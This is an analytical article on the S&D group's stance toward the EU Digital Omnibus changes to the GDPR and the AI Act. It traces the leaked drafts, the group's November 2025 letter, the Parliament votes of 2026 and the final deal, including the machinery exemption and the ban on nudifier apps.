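# The S&D Group's stance on the EU Digital Omnibus changes to the GDPR and the AI Act

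## The Commission's proposals and the votes in Parliament

The Progressive Alliance of Socialists and Democrats (S&D), the centre-left group in the European Parliament, had 136 members in June 2026, making it the second-largest group after the centre-right European People's Party (EPP). On 19 November 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Digital Omnibus, which consists of two regulations. (In the EU, an omnibus is one law that amends many others.) The AI omnibus would delay and trim parts of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. The data omnibus would loosen parts of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. The S&D opposed any delay to the AI Act, but in June 2026 most of its members voted for a text that delays parts of it. The GDPR changes had not become law by October 2026.

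### How an EU law passes

The Commission drafts laws, and Parliament and the Council, which represents the 27 national governments, then decide on them as equals. In Parliament, a proposal goes first to one or more committees. One member, the rapporteur, leads the work, and each of the other political groups names a shadow rapporteur to negotiate for it. The committees adopt a report, which the plenary (all the members) can accept or reject as Parliament's negotiating mandate. Parliament, the Council and the Commission then meet in a trilogue to agree on a common text, which goes back to Parliament and the Council for a final vote.

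The two proposals went through this procedure separately. The AI omnibus went to the internal market and civil liberties committees. Its rapporteurs were Arba Kokalari of the EPP and Michael McNamara of the liberal Renew group (Niestadt, 2026, *Parliament's emerging position on the Digital Omnibus on AI*), so the S&D did not lead the drafting. The industry and civil liberties committees share the data omnibus, which has moved far more slowly. According to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, it had still not reached trilogue in October 2026, three months after the AI text became law.

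### The Commission's reasons

The Commission's general aim was to make European companies more competitive. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, had warned in a 2024 report that heavy regulation could hold them back against foreign rivals. The Commission wants to cut administrative burdens by at least 25%, and by 35% for small and medium-sized firms, before the end of 2029, a target it repeats in *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025).

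The AI Act also faced practical problems. The harmonised technical standards that companies were supposed to work from were late. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster, cites communications from the responsible standards committee indicating that the full set might not be ready before December 2026, four months after the first high-risk rules were due to start. Member states had also been slow to designate the authorities that would enforce the Act. The EU's data protection authorities objected to several of the amendments but supported the aim of fixing these problems.

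The Commission said its proposals would save up to €5 billion by 2029. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, the official summary of the data omnibus, puts the savings at "at least" €5 billion over three years, made up of at least €1 billion a year plus €1 billion in one-off savings. Those amounts add up to €4 billion over three years, unless the annual savings exceed the stated minimum.

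The Commission expects the cookie changes alone to save businesses over €800 million a year. For the AI changes, the estimate is up to €429.5 million a year, including €222.75 million from dropping a duty to train staff and between €68 million and €204 million from the delay (Niestadt, 2026, *Digital Omnibus on AI*). For the GDPR amendments, the Commission argued that it could not calculate exact savings but that legal certainty would bring some. The €5 billion figure is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular change, such as a new definition of personal data, is worth having. The Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank, makes the more basic complaint in *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) that the Commission counted savings but left out costs, such as those of adapting to the new rules or enforcing them with less information.

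The European Commission carried out no impact assessment for either proposal. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the text of the AI omnibus, calls the amendments "technical in nature" and says there were no policy options worth comparing. That reasoning is hard to accept for a delay of over a year to rules meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. The Commission could at least have compared the delay with keeping the existing dates.

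### What the AI omnibus proposed

The AI Act places its heaviest duties, short of a ban, on high-risk AI systems. A system is high-risk if it is used in certain ways in areas listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement, or if it is part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device, which Annex I covers. The duties cover training data, technical documentation, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Article 27 also requires certain users to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they deploy a system. These rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2027 for Annex I systems.

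The Commission proposed to "stop the clock", a Brussels term for postponing duties already in law. The new start date would depend on the Commission deciding that standards or other support tools were sufficiently available. The rules would apply to Annex III systems six months after that decision and to Annex I systems twelve months after it. For example, if the Commission had made the decision on 1 January 2027, the rules for hiring software would have started on 1 July 2027. Without a decision, the rules would start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I, so the maximum delays would be 16 and 12 months respectively.

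*European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (Armangau, 2025) reported the same day that experts and members of Parliament regretted the retreat from rules adopted only a year before. In *Commission's Digital Omnibus is a major rollback of EU digital protections* (2025), the digital rights network EDRi complained of a delay "without a clear timeline". The final dates partly address that objection, but companies and regulators still could not have known when, before those dates, the duties would begin. Some in industry also disliked this uncertainty; CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, wanted the delay but asked for fixed dates.

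Three smaller changes turned out to be nearly as contentious.

The first is AI literacy. The Act obliges companies that provide or use AI systems to make sure their staff understand them well enough. The Commission wanted to replace this with a duty on itself and the member states to encourage training, though users of high-risk systems would keep their training obligations. The €222.75 million comes from this change, but the Jacques Delors Centre doubts that firms could train staff meaningfully without spending some of it.

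Under the AI Act, a provider whose system falls in an Annex III area may conclude that it is not high-risk because it performs only a narrow or procedural task, such as sorting job applications into folders. The provider judges this itself but has to enter the system in an EU database, which gives the public a record of who has claimed the exemption. The Commission proposed to drop the entry and keep the self-assessment. It put the saving at €100 per company, or €148,500 a year in total, which is very little for the loss of that record.

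The AI Act already let providers of high-risk systems use special category data to find and correct bias. The GDPR uses this term for data on ethnicity, health, religion, sexual orientation, political opinion and similar matters. A bank, for example, can hardly check whether its credit scoring disadvantages an ethnic minority without knowing who belongs to it. The Commission would extend the permission, with safeguards, to providers and users of all AI systems and models. The data protection authorities did not reject the idea but called for strict limits to prevent abuse.

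The proposal also gave the Commission's AI Office more supervisory power and gave generative AI systems already on the market six extra months to start marking their output as AI-generated.

### What the data omnibus proposed for the GDPR

The data omnibus is the broader of the two. It merges three other data laws into the Data Act and creates a single portal for reporting cybersecurity incidents. *A Digital Omnibus* (Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė, 2026), a study for Parliament's internal market committee, distinguishes this sort of streamlining, which industry generally welcomes, from substantive changes to existing safeguards. The study finds that the GDPR amendments are the most far-reaching part of the package.

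Under the Commission's proposal, whether data counts as personal would depend on who holds it. If a hospital replaces its patients' names with codes, keeps the key and sends the file to a software company, data protection authorities have traditionally treated the file as personal data for everyone, since somebody can still identify the patients. The proposal would keep it personal data for the hospital, but not for the company if the company has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. The GDPR would then no longer cover what the company does with the file. The Commission says it is only codifying a September 2025 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, *EDPS v SRB*. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, the watchdog for the EU's own institutions, replied that the proposal clearly goes beyond the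 Court's case law. The proposal would also let the Commission set technical criteria for when coded data stops being personal for a given company.

A new Article 88c would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. This legal basis allows them to process personal data without consent if their interest outweighs the person's rights. A firm training a chatbot on old forum posts would not have to ask each author for consent, but it would have to weigh their rights against its own interest, and any author could object without giving a reason. Laws that require consent would still apply. The European Commission's *Digital Package*, a set of questions and answers, describes the proposal as in line with an earlier opinion of the Board, so the legal change may be smaller than it seems. The privacy organisation noyb warned that without proper safeguards people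 would find it hard to opt out.

Some of those forum posts will mention an illness or a religion. Article 9 of the GDPR gives such data special protection, but a developer who collects text in bulk can hardly avoid collecting some. The proposal would allow this data to remain in a training set if the developer tries to avoid collecting it and removes it where feasible. If removal would take disproportionate effort, the developer would have to keep the data out of the system's answers. Both data protection bodies favoured an exception of this kind but found its scope unclear and its safeguards insufficient.

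The dispute over access requests is older, and the German government had pushed for change. Anyone can ask an organisation for the data it holds about them. A dismissed employee, for example, might do so to gather evidence against a former employer. The proposal would let the employer refuse or charge a fee if the request is excessive or made for purposes unrelated to data protection. This would stop some nuisance requests, but it would also require organisations to judge the requester's motives. Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė report this as a main worry, because people also use the right of access to hold organisations to account in matters other than data protection.

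Most of the cookie rules would move from the ePrivacy Directive to the GDPR, which carries heavier fines. Users could refuse cookies with one click, and the website could not ask again for six months. Websites would not need consent just to count visitors. Later, people could set their preferences once in their browser, and websites would have to respect them, with an exemption for media companies. EDRi, which opposed nearly everything else in the package, called this browser signal its one positive element.

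### The seats, and a precedent from the week before

Parliament had 718 members in June 2026, so a majority was 360 votes if everyone voted. The S&D had usually looked for majorities in the centre, with the EPP and Renew. The groups to the right of the EPP are the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR, 81 seats) and two far-right groups, Patriots for Europe (PfE, 85) and Europe of Sovereign Nations (ESN, 27).

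| Combination, June 2026 | Seats | Compared with 360 |
|---|---|---|
| EPP (184), S&D (136), Renew (77) | 397 | 37 over |
| EPP, PfE, ECR, ESN | 377 | 17 over |
| EPP, PfE, ECR | 350 | 10 short |
| All members outside EPP, PfE, ECR and ESN | 341 | 19 short |

The S&D could not win without votes from the EPP or from further right, even with every other member on its side. The EPP could win without the S&D, but that majority was less secure than one with the centre. It needed the ESN or a handful of votes from elsewhere, and it left room for only 17 defections at full attendance. These margins are rough, because groups rarely vote as one and most votes need only a majority of those cast. Even so, the S&D had limited bargaining power. It could offer the EPP a safer and more respectable majority, but it could not block a text by withholding its votes.

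The EPP had already used the alternative six days before the Digital Omnibus came out. It did so on the first of the Commission's omnibus packages, which cut companies' duties to report on sustainability and check their supply chains for abuses. On 13 October 2025 the legal affairs committee had approved a compromise between the centrist groups. The plenary then rejected it by 318 votes to 309, with 34 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs to vote on simplified sustainability and due diligence rules in November*.

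On 13 November the rapporteur, Jörgen Warborn of the EPP, won approval for a much looser text by 382 votes to 249, with 13 abstentions. *'Omnibus'*, a report by the Brussels news agency Agence Europe, identifies the majority as the EPP, PfE, ECR and ESN. The S&D lost a good deal in the vote. The centrist compromise had applied the reporting rules to companies with more than 1,000 employees. The new text raised that threshold to 1,750 and dropped the obligation to draw up climate transition plans.

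The same majority had formed before, on resolutions and on a deforestation law. This time it passed several dozen amendments, and members had expected it. René Repasi, who negotiated for the S&D, accused the EPP of having "torpedoed" any compromise, as Dawn's *EU MPs back weakening of green business rules* reports. Warborn said he had tried and failed to reach a deal with the centre, and so had to find his majority elsewhere. He added that the centrist groups were still negotiating on other files.

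## The group's objections and conditions in November 2025

On 11 November 2025, eight days before the Commission presented the Digital Omnibus, the S&D Group published an open letter to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of it. The German news site Netzpolitik.org had already published leaked drafts of both regulations. The letter, *Safeguarding Europe's Regulatory Leadership in the Upcoming Digital Omnibus* (2025), is the group's fullest statement of its position from that month. Because the group was responding to drafts, it objected to some provisions that the Commission then removed. It also opposed a delay to the AI Act before the Commission had proposed one.

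### The leak and the six signatories

The Commission had planned to review its digital laws in 2026, gather evidence and propose targeted changes. The leaked draft instead rewrote central parts of the GDPR. According to noyb, some Commission departments had five working days to comment on more than 180 pages. noyb traced many of the GDPR changes to a German government paper that had leaked the week before. It also wrote that almost all the member states that gave their views wanted no change. Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package* describes a more even split: Estonia, France, Austria and Slovenia opposed reopening the GDPR, while Czechia, Finland and Poland proposed targeted amendments and Germany wanted more extensive changes.

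Six members signed for the group. Alex Agius Saliba of Malta is its vice-president for digital policy. Birgit Sippel of Germany coordinates its members on the civil liberties committee, and Laura Ballarín of Spain those on the internal market committee. The other three had each led Parliament's work on a digital law: Brando Benifei of Italy on the AI Act, Christel Schaldemose of Denmark on the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, and Romana Jerković of Croatia on the EU's digital identity rules. Most of the AI Act had yet to apply when they signed.

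### The definition of personal data

Under the leaked draft, information would count as personal data only for a company that could itself identify the person. The signatories wrote that this would open "huge loopholes" and "drastically shrink" the GDPR's scope, and wondered whether the regulation would still have "any addressees at all". The Commission kept the change in the proposal it published on 19 November.

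Their legal argument starts from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects private life and communications in Article 7 and personal data in Article 8. The Charter ranks above ordinary EU legislation, so Parliament and the Council cannot use a regulation to remove rights it guarantees. The signatories invoked both articles without explaining how a new definition of personal data would breach them. noyb argued that the Court of Justice would be unlikely to accept a much narrower definition, because Article 8 itself uses the term "personal data" and the Court has read it broadly for more than 20 years.

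The Court had ruled on this question two months earlier, in *EDPS v SRB*, which undercuts the argument. The Single Resolution Board, the EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank. The Board replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which did not have the key. Several people complained that the Board had never told them Deloitte would receive their data. The European Data Protection Supervisor sided with them, and the Board went to court.

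In September 2025 the Court of Justice held that coded data may not be personal data for a recipient if the coding prevents that recipient from identifying anyone. The Commission's definition of personal data rests on the same principle. Michael McGrath, the justice commissioner, told the press that the GDPR amendments "reflect significant judgements" of the Court, according to IAPP's *European Commission proposes significant reforms to GDPR, AI Act*. The S&D letter is weak here because it presents the change as a "watering-down" without mentioning that the recent ruling had already accepted the basic idea.

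The ruling supports the Commission less than McGrath suggested. The Board lost on the issue that had started the case. The Court assessed the duty to inform people from the Board's perspective when it collected the comments, and the Board knew then who everyone was. It should therefore have named Deloitte, whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone. The Court also repeated an earlier holding that data can become personal when its holder passes it to someone who can identify the people in it, and that it then becomes personal, indirectly, for the original holder too. Under the Commission's text, by contrast, data would not become personal for a company merely because a possible later recipient could identify the person.

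That sentence matters most in online advertising. Suppose a data broker identifies people only by cookie numbers and sells their browsing histories to a retailer that can match the numbers to customer accounts. The GDPR may well apply to the broker under the Court's reasoning, but under the proposal the broker would have a good argument that it does not. Greens/EFA's *Safeguard strong rules for European tech sovereignty* (2025), a letter from the day after the S&D's, made this point more precisely than the S&D did, warning of brokers claiming they "only" know a device ID or cookie number.

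The S&D's objection to part of the proposed definition of personal data was sound but overstated. The GDPR would still bind employers, banks and hospitals, because they know who their staff, customers and patients are.

### Sensitive data, access requests and tracking

The leaked draft's most far-reaching change was to Article 9, which protects special category data. The article would have covered only data that "directly reveal" a trait such as religion or sexual orientation. *EU Digital Omnibus Package* (2025), a summary of the leak by the law firm Gibson Dunn, calls this a marked departure from current practice. noyb gave the example of an employer who infers from other data that an employee is pregnant and dismisses her. Article 9 would no longer have covered that inference, though it would still have covered a woman's own announcement of her pregnancy.

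The signatories called this "unacceptable" and said it contradicted the Court's case law. They were right about the case law. In *Lindenapotheke*, a 2024 case about a German pharmacy selling through Amazon, the Court held that a customer's order for pharmacy-only medicine is health data even if the medicine needs no prescription, because information about the customer's health can be inferred from it. The signatories went too far only in claiming that companies could have "freely processed" inferred data. Companies would still have needed an ordinary legal basis, such as legitimate interest, and would have had to weigh the person's rights.

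The Commission dropped the restriction before publication. Anu Talus, chair of the European Data Protection Board, said she was "quite relieved" (Newman, 2025, *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*). The S&D can claim some credit, but noyb and the liberal Renew group had attacked the same clause. The Commission kept two new exceptions to Article 9, as the legal news site Mondaq notes. One is the exception for sensitive data left over in AI training sets, and the other covers identity checks using biometric data, such as a fingerprint, that stays under the person's control.

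In the letter, the signatories did not separately object to letting companies rely on legitimate interest to train AI, and mentioned AI training only as one possible use of inferred sensitive data. This omission is surprising because noyb called the same clause a blank cheque for AI companies, and a statement in the Greens/EFA press release *Digitaler Omnibus* of 18 November called the AI training changes "particularly troubling".

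The Commission gave little ground on access requests. The leaked draft would have let organisations reject a request as abusive if it was made for reasons other than data protection. The signatories replied that this would "severely undermine" a right in Article 8 of the Charter, which gives everyone access to data collected about them and the right to have it corrected. Case law supports them too. In *FT v DW* (2023), a patient who suspected a dentist of bad treatment asked for a copy of the dental records, and the Court held that the patient did not have to give a reason and that the first copy had to be free. noyb feared that the leaked wording would also reach requests to correct or delete data. The published clause on motives concerns access, but it could still affect a patient preparing a lawsuit.

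The tracking rules changed more between the two texts. The ePrivacy Directive generally requires consent before a website or app stores or reads information on someone's device. The leaked draft would have allowed this under any legal basis in the GDPR, including legitimate interest. The signatories predicted an "ad-tech free-for-all" and questioned whether the change was compatible with the right to confidential communications in Article 7 of the Charter. noyb thought Google might have been able to argue that it could take data from Android apps to train Gemini.

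In the published version, consent is again the rule for accessing personal data on a device. Arendt's *EU Commission unveils Digital Omnibus* lists four situations in which a company would not need consent, including providing a service the user has asked for and keeping that service secure. This met much of the objection. The signatories had also criticised the exemption that lets media companies ignore a user's browser settings, but the Commission kept it. They distrusted the browser settings themselves as an "industry-driven" form of consent, whereas EDRi welcomed them. EDRi's view seems better, provided that companies really have to obey the settings, because one refusal in the browser would save people from refusing on every site.

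### The AI Act

The group had less effect on the AI text. Most of what it opposed in the leaked draft remained in the 19 November version, which also added the delay.

| What the group opposed | Leaked draft | Published proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Any delay to the high-risk rules | At most a possibility | Up to 16 months |
| Removing Article 27 | Not among the reported changes | Article 27 unchanged |
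| Changing Annex III or the definitions | Not among the reported changes | Annex III unchanged; new definitions only for company sizes |
| Ending companies' duty to train staff in AI | Included | Included |
| Fewer systems in the public database | Included | Included |
| Wider use of sensitive data to correct bias | Included | Included |

Accounts of the leaked draft differ on whether it would delay the AI Act. Table.Media's *Digital Omnibus* (2025) reported on 10 November that there would be no "stop-the-clock" for the Act, while datenrecht.ch's *Omnibus I und II zur Vereinfachung des EU-Digitalrechts* (2025), a Swiss summary, mentioned a "possible" adjustment of the deadlines. The clearest postponement in the draft, described in CMS's *LEAKED* (2025), gave generative AI systems already on the market an extra year to start marking their output. The signatories did not mention this grace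 period, and the Commission cut it to six months. Pressure for a longer delay to the high-risk rules came from governments, with Germany and France jointly backing a one-year postponement.

The signatories anticipated a delay to the AI Act. They wrote that the S&D "firmly opposes any delay" because it would create legal uncertainty and expose people to the harms the Act was meant to prevent. They also objected to amending the Act before it was fully in force and "without fact-based assessment", contrary to the Commission's own guidelines on lawmaking. The Commission then published the proposal without an impact assessment, which supported their objection about the lack of assessment.

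Their alternative was to finish the technical standards quickly and have the AI Office issue guidance. But the standards were already late, and the letter contains no plan for what to do if they were still missing in August 2026. Companies can legally comply without them, but a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the rules. Without one, a small firm has to work out for itself what terms such as "appropriate" accuracy mean. The Greens had a better argument against waiting. They said a pause would reward those who had worked to slow the standards down and remove the incentive to finish them.

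The group's only "red line" is confusingly worded: "Removing Article 27 from the proposal would be a red line for our Group". It almost certainly means that the omnibus must not delete Article 27 of the AI Act, on fundamental rights impact assessments. The sentence is in the part of the letter on the AI Act, directly after a promise to resist any lower protection for citizens. Read literally, it refers to an article of the Commission's proposal, but the proposal had no Article 27 to remove. The signatories seem to have written in a hurry, since they also addressed Virkkunen by her predecessor's title.

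Article 27 applies mainly to public bodies and private companies that provide public services, and to banks and insurers for certain uses. For example, a city that wants to use a high-risk system to decide on housing benefits must first set out who will be affected, how the system could harm them, who will supervise it and what the city will do if something goes wrong. The fear that this duty might disappear had some basis, since the Greens wrote that lobbyists wanted changes to the assessment, and EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) later described pressure to weaken or remove it. Keeping the assessment was the group's firmest demand, but the Commission did not go on to propose deleting it. The text of the AI omnibus also provides for guidelines with a template for carrying it out.

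The group also did not want the Commission to use Annex III or the definitions to change which systems the Act covers, and the Commission did not try. The new definitions concern small and medium-sized companies and "small mid-caps", somewhat larger firms that would also get simpler paperwork and special consideration when authorities set fines.

The signatories used softer language on the remaining three points, which left the group some room to negotiate. They wrote that providers and users of AI "must" improve their staff's AI literacy, but did not call this a condition for the group's vote. They were "extremely worried" about fewer registrations but only "concerned" about using sensitive data to correct bias. On bias, they cited only data protection and privacy in general, and did not discuss how a developer should find discrimination without such data.

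### What simplification the group would accept

In its letter, the S&D accepted streamlining and clarification that reduce "unnecessary overlap and unjustified burden", provided they do not weaken legal certainty, enforcement capacity or people's fundamental rights. The group wanted the Commission to focus on making the laws consistent with each other and explaining them better, without drawing staff and attention away from enforcement.

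The Group applied the same test to the other laws in the package. It was open to making the data laws more consistent but warned that merging "bits and pieces" of them could produce something more complicated. It would accept streamlining in cybersecurity if companies kept their reporting duties. A single portal for reporting incidents could pass the test, since a company hit by a cyberattack would file one report instead of several and the authorities would still receive the information. Dropping the database entry for AI systems would fail because the public would lose the information.

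The conditions are loose because the letter does not name any existing duty that the group would give up or explain how to tell a justified burden from an unjustified one. The Commission could also use the group's first condition against it by arguing that a delay until the standards are ready gives companies more legal certainty, whereas the group said it would give them less. Both can be right, since a delay can reduce certainty for a company that has already prepared for August 2026 and increase it for one that is still waiting for standards.

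### The reactions on and after 19 November

The group still opposed the package after the changes to the draft. On 19 November it said the package "would recklessly undermine the EU's digital legal framework", as quoted in Agence Europe's *'omnibus' simplification package marks start of long battle over EU's digital framework*. The S&D, the Greens and The Left were already planning to reject the Commission's proposals, though they did not have the votes to do so alone. Planning to reject the proposals was a tougher position than the S&D had taken in the letter, where it offered "constructive dialogue".

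The Greens agreed with the S&D on nearly every point but emphasised Europe's dependence on American technology more. According to Agence Europe, they said the Commission appeared to be giving in to the Trump administration and to lobbyists for big technology companies. Like the S&D, they accepted targeted clarifications where laws impose the same duty twice.

Renew was closer to the S&D before the proposal came out than after. On 12 November five of its members, including the group's chair, Valérie Hayer, asked the Commission to withdraw anything that conflicted with fundamental rights and privacy, as Stieffatre reports in *European Parliament up in arms over Commission's plan*. The change to Article 9 alarmed them most. They also urged the Commission not to weaken control of the riskiest AI systems. A week later Renew was divided. It still had "major concerns" but liked some of the measures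 for businesses. The Commission had by then dropped the restriction on inferred sensitive data, which may have made it easier for the more business-minded liberals to support the rest.

The EPP welcomed the package and hoped for rapid adoption. Aura Salla, a Finnish EPP member who had previously run Meta's lobbying office in Brussels, had already called for reopening the GDPR. Virkkunen, who had sat in Parliament for the EPP until 2024, argued for the changes more fully at the Commission's press conference. She said Europe needed to get rid of "regulatory clutter" and move from making rules to building innovation. She also said companies needed more time for the high-risk AI rules because the standards were behind schedule. She insisted that the Commission still supported high standards of privacy, fairness and security.

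Her argument about the standards was the strongest for the package, and the S&D had no full answer to it. It does not extend to the GDPR, which companies had been applying since 2018 and which did not depend on any pending standards.

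## The AI Act changes: from opposing a delay to voting for it, December 2025 to July 2026

In March 2026, four months after the S&D had planned to reject the whole package, most of its members voted for a version of the AI omnibus that kept the longest delay the Commission had proposed. In June they voted for the final law. Few S&D members voted against the text, but more abstained in June than in March.

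| Vote in 2026 | All members: for, against, abstaining | S&D: for, against, abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| Committees, 18 March | 101, 9, 8 | 21, 0, 3 |
| Plenary, 26 March | 569, 45, 23 | 101, 2, 3 |
| Plenary, 16 June | 423, 57, 174 | 114, 4, 11 |

### The votes in March

Brando Benifei, who signed the November letter, negotiated for the S&D in the internal market committee. Kristian Vigenin of Bulgaria did so in the civil liberties committee, as Stieffatre reports in *Major digital files this year have their rapporteurs in European Parliament*. The two negotiators had little time, because Kokalari and McNamara formally became rapporteurs on 21 January and the high-risk rules would start on 2 August unless a new law was in force by then.

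By March, there was little dispute over the delay. Agence Europe's *MEPs finalise their negotiations on report revising AI Act* describes a compromise text of 11 March in which the rapporteurs kept the delayed timetable for high-risk systems, as the Council had. Parliament and the Council therefore both entered the trilogue wanting the postponement that the S&D had "firmly" opposed in November.

Three S&D members, Katarina Barley, Birgit Sippel and Cecilia Strada, abstained in the committee vote on 18 March, according to the roll call attached to the committees' report (European Parliament, 2026). Eight days later, Sippel and Strada abstained again in plenary, along with Nora Mebarek, and two members voted against, according to the European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2026). Three French Socialists who had voted in favour (Christophe Clergeau, Murielle Laurent and Chloé Ridel)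 later put on record that they had meant to abstain, but such corrections do not change the result.

Of the letter's six signatories, Alex Agius Saliba and Christel Schaldemose voted for the text on 26 March and Sippel abstained. The roll call records no vote from Benifei, Laura Ballarín or Romana Jerković. Members miss votes for many reasons, so the missing votes are not evidence of dissent.

The three groups to the right of the EPP backed an amendment to the article that sets the AI Act's start dates. It failed by 189 votes to 438 because all but one of the EPP members who took part voted against it, along with the S&D, Renew, the Greens and The Left. The right-wing groups still voted for the compromise afterwards, which brought its total to 569 votes. The EPP had sided with those groups on the sustainability rules in November, when the Patriots celebrated a "political shift", according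 to Brussels Signal's *‘EPP joins new right-wing majority’ in European Parliament, say Patriots* (2025).

### What fixing the dates gained

Parliament replaced the Commission's flexible start with fixed dates, using the Commission's final dates of 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a reprint of Parliament's press release, gives the reason as "predictability and legal certainty". The adopted law keeps these dates.

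Fixed dates make planning easier. A bank buying credit-scoring software now knows when the duties begin and no longer has to guess when the Commission will decide. Fixed dates also weaken an incentive that worried the Greens. Under the Commission's version, companies involved in writing the standards could have delayed the rules, up to the final date, by working slowly. Now they gain nothing by working slowly unless the EU postpones the rules again.

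But the Commission's version could have brought the rules in before Parliament's fixed dates. For example, a decision on 1 January 2027 that the standards were ready would have started the rules for hiring software five months early and those for AI in medical devices seven months early. Fixing the dates dealt with much of the S&D's objection about legal uncertainty, but it did not reduce the harm that a delay could cause and may have slightly increased it. The trade association CCIA Europe had also asked for fixed dates, so it is hard to count them as a concession to the S&D.

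### The smaller demands

The group did better on the points where its November language had been softer. The amendments of 26 March, in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), reversed or limited several of the Commission's cuts. Benifei and Vigenin took these amendments into the negotiations as their position, but the trilogue text replaced them in June, so the wording of the law may differ.

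Parliament refused to drop the database entry for systems that their providers judge not to be high-risk. It called the entry "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" and proposed only to shorten what companies have to fill in. This is close to what the S&D wanted. The public would still see who had claimed the exemption, but in less detail.

Parliament's amendment weakened the AI literacy duty. Companies would no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough, only to "support" their AI literacy, with guidance from the Commission. A company might meet that duty by offering an optional course, even if few employees take it. But the duty would stay with companies, as the signatories had wanted, and Vigenin later listed training and literacy requirements among the things the final deal preserved.

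Parliament accepted the wider use of sensitive data to correct bias, but on stricter terms. The Commission would have allowed it where "necessary", with appropriate safeguards. Parliament's text required it to be "strictly necessary" and applied the same conditions that already bind providers of high-risk systems. Those conditions rule out sensitive data if other data, such as synthetic data, would work. The stricter terms met part of the signatories' concern.

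Annex III, which the group had wanted left alone, still covers employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes. But Parliament's March text, which 101 S&D members voted for, did narrow the Act in another way. Under a new recital (an introductory paragraph that guides interpretation), AI built into a regulated product performs a safety function only if the product needs it to meet EU safety requirements. In a lift, for example, software that stops the doors closing on someone would count, but software that predicts which floor to wait at would not. The distinction is reasonable, but it limits which systems are high-risk.

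Another March amendment fits the group's idea of acceptable simplification. A high-risk system that already met the EU's cybersecurity rules for digital products would count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements where the two overlap. The manufacturer would not have to prove the same thing twice, and users would lose no protection.

### Article 27

The fundamental rights impact assessment, a red line for the S&D Group, remained in the AI Act. The Commission had never proposed removing it, so keeping it is little evidence of the group's bargaining strength.

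The assessment will also start later, because it is one of the postponed duties for high-risk systems. For a city's housing-benefit system, it becomes compulsory only in December 2027. The GDPR may require the city to assess the risks to personal data in the meantime, but that assessment is narrower. The civil liberties network Liberties also argued that the final deal risks blurring the distinction between two safeguards, so that companies could treat narrower checks as sufficient. If that happens, Article 27 will remain in the Act but have less effect than the S&D intended.

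### Machinery and the deal of 7 May

Parliament and the Council had expected to finish in late April but missed that date because they disagreed about Annex I, the list of regulated products. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, led those who wanted to exempt every product that EU safety law already regulates, according to L'Indipendente's *L'AI Act ancora non c'è ma Bruxelles ha già allentato le norme* (2026). The implied promise was that the EU would later write the AI Act's controls into the separate laws for each type of product. The deal negotiators reached in the early hours of 7 May exempts only machinery.

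It does this by moving machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B. The AI Act's high-risk duties apply directly to products in Section A, such as medical devices and lifts. For products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, the duties reach makers only through the laws for those products. If a factory robot uses AI to stop its arm when a worker comes near, its maker will now be regulated under machinery law for that AI, and the worker's protection will depend on how fully machinery law takes over the AI Act's requirements. For this reason, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also amends the EU's 2023 machinery regulation, which the Commission's proposal would not have changed.

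The change conflicts with the S&D's opposition to "any attempt" to alter the Act's scope. It might still meet the group's other criterion, that simplification should remove unnecessary overlap, if machinery law ends up giving the same protection. Liberties did not expect that, and called the change a loophole and a direct demand of German industry. The exemption is small compared with what Merz wanted, but it is unclear how much credit the S&D's negotiators can take for limiting it, since the other groups and 27 governments also had to agree.

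### The ban on "nudifier" apps

The largest addition to the Act, a ban on AI nudification apps, was not in the Commission's proposal. People had used Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to digitally undress women and children in images. The Commission considered this already illegal, but several members of Parliament wanted the AI Act to name such apps. The rapporteurs' first draft had no ban, according to Digital Watch's *EU split widens over ban on AI nudification apps*. Greens/EFA claims the ban as its own amendment, while Agence Europe reports that the March compromise followed the Council's example.

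Parliament's March text would have banned AI that produces realistic sexual images of an identifiable person without that person's consent. It exempted providers with effective measures against such use, so a general image generator with working filters would have stayed legal, unlike an app built to undress people. The adopted law contains two bans, one on nudifying tools and one on using AI to make child sexual abuse material. Both apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

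These bans are the clearest improvement in the final text. They were not among the S&D's demands in November.

### The case for rejecting the deal

The two committees approved the deal on 2 June by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions (Agence Europe, *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light from European Parliament’s competent*, 2026). Opposition was stronger outside Parliament, where Amnesty International and eight other organisations called on Parliament and the governments to reject the deal (*EU*, 2026). They argued that the text weakens the AI Act and normalises using an omnibus to reopen "hard-won fundamental rights protections". EDRi adds in *AI Omnibus deal* (2026) that the deal delays key protections and weakens transparency, when the EU could have helped companies with guidance and resources and enforced the Act properly.

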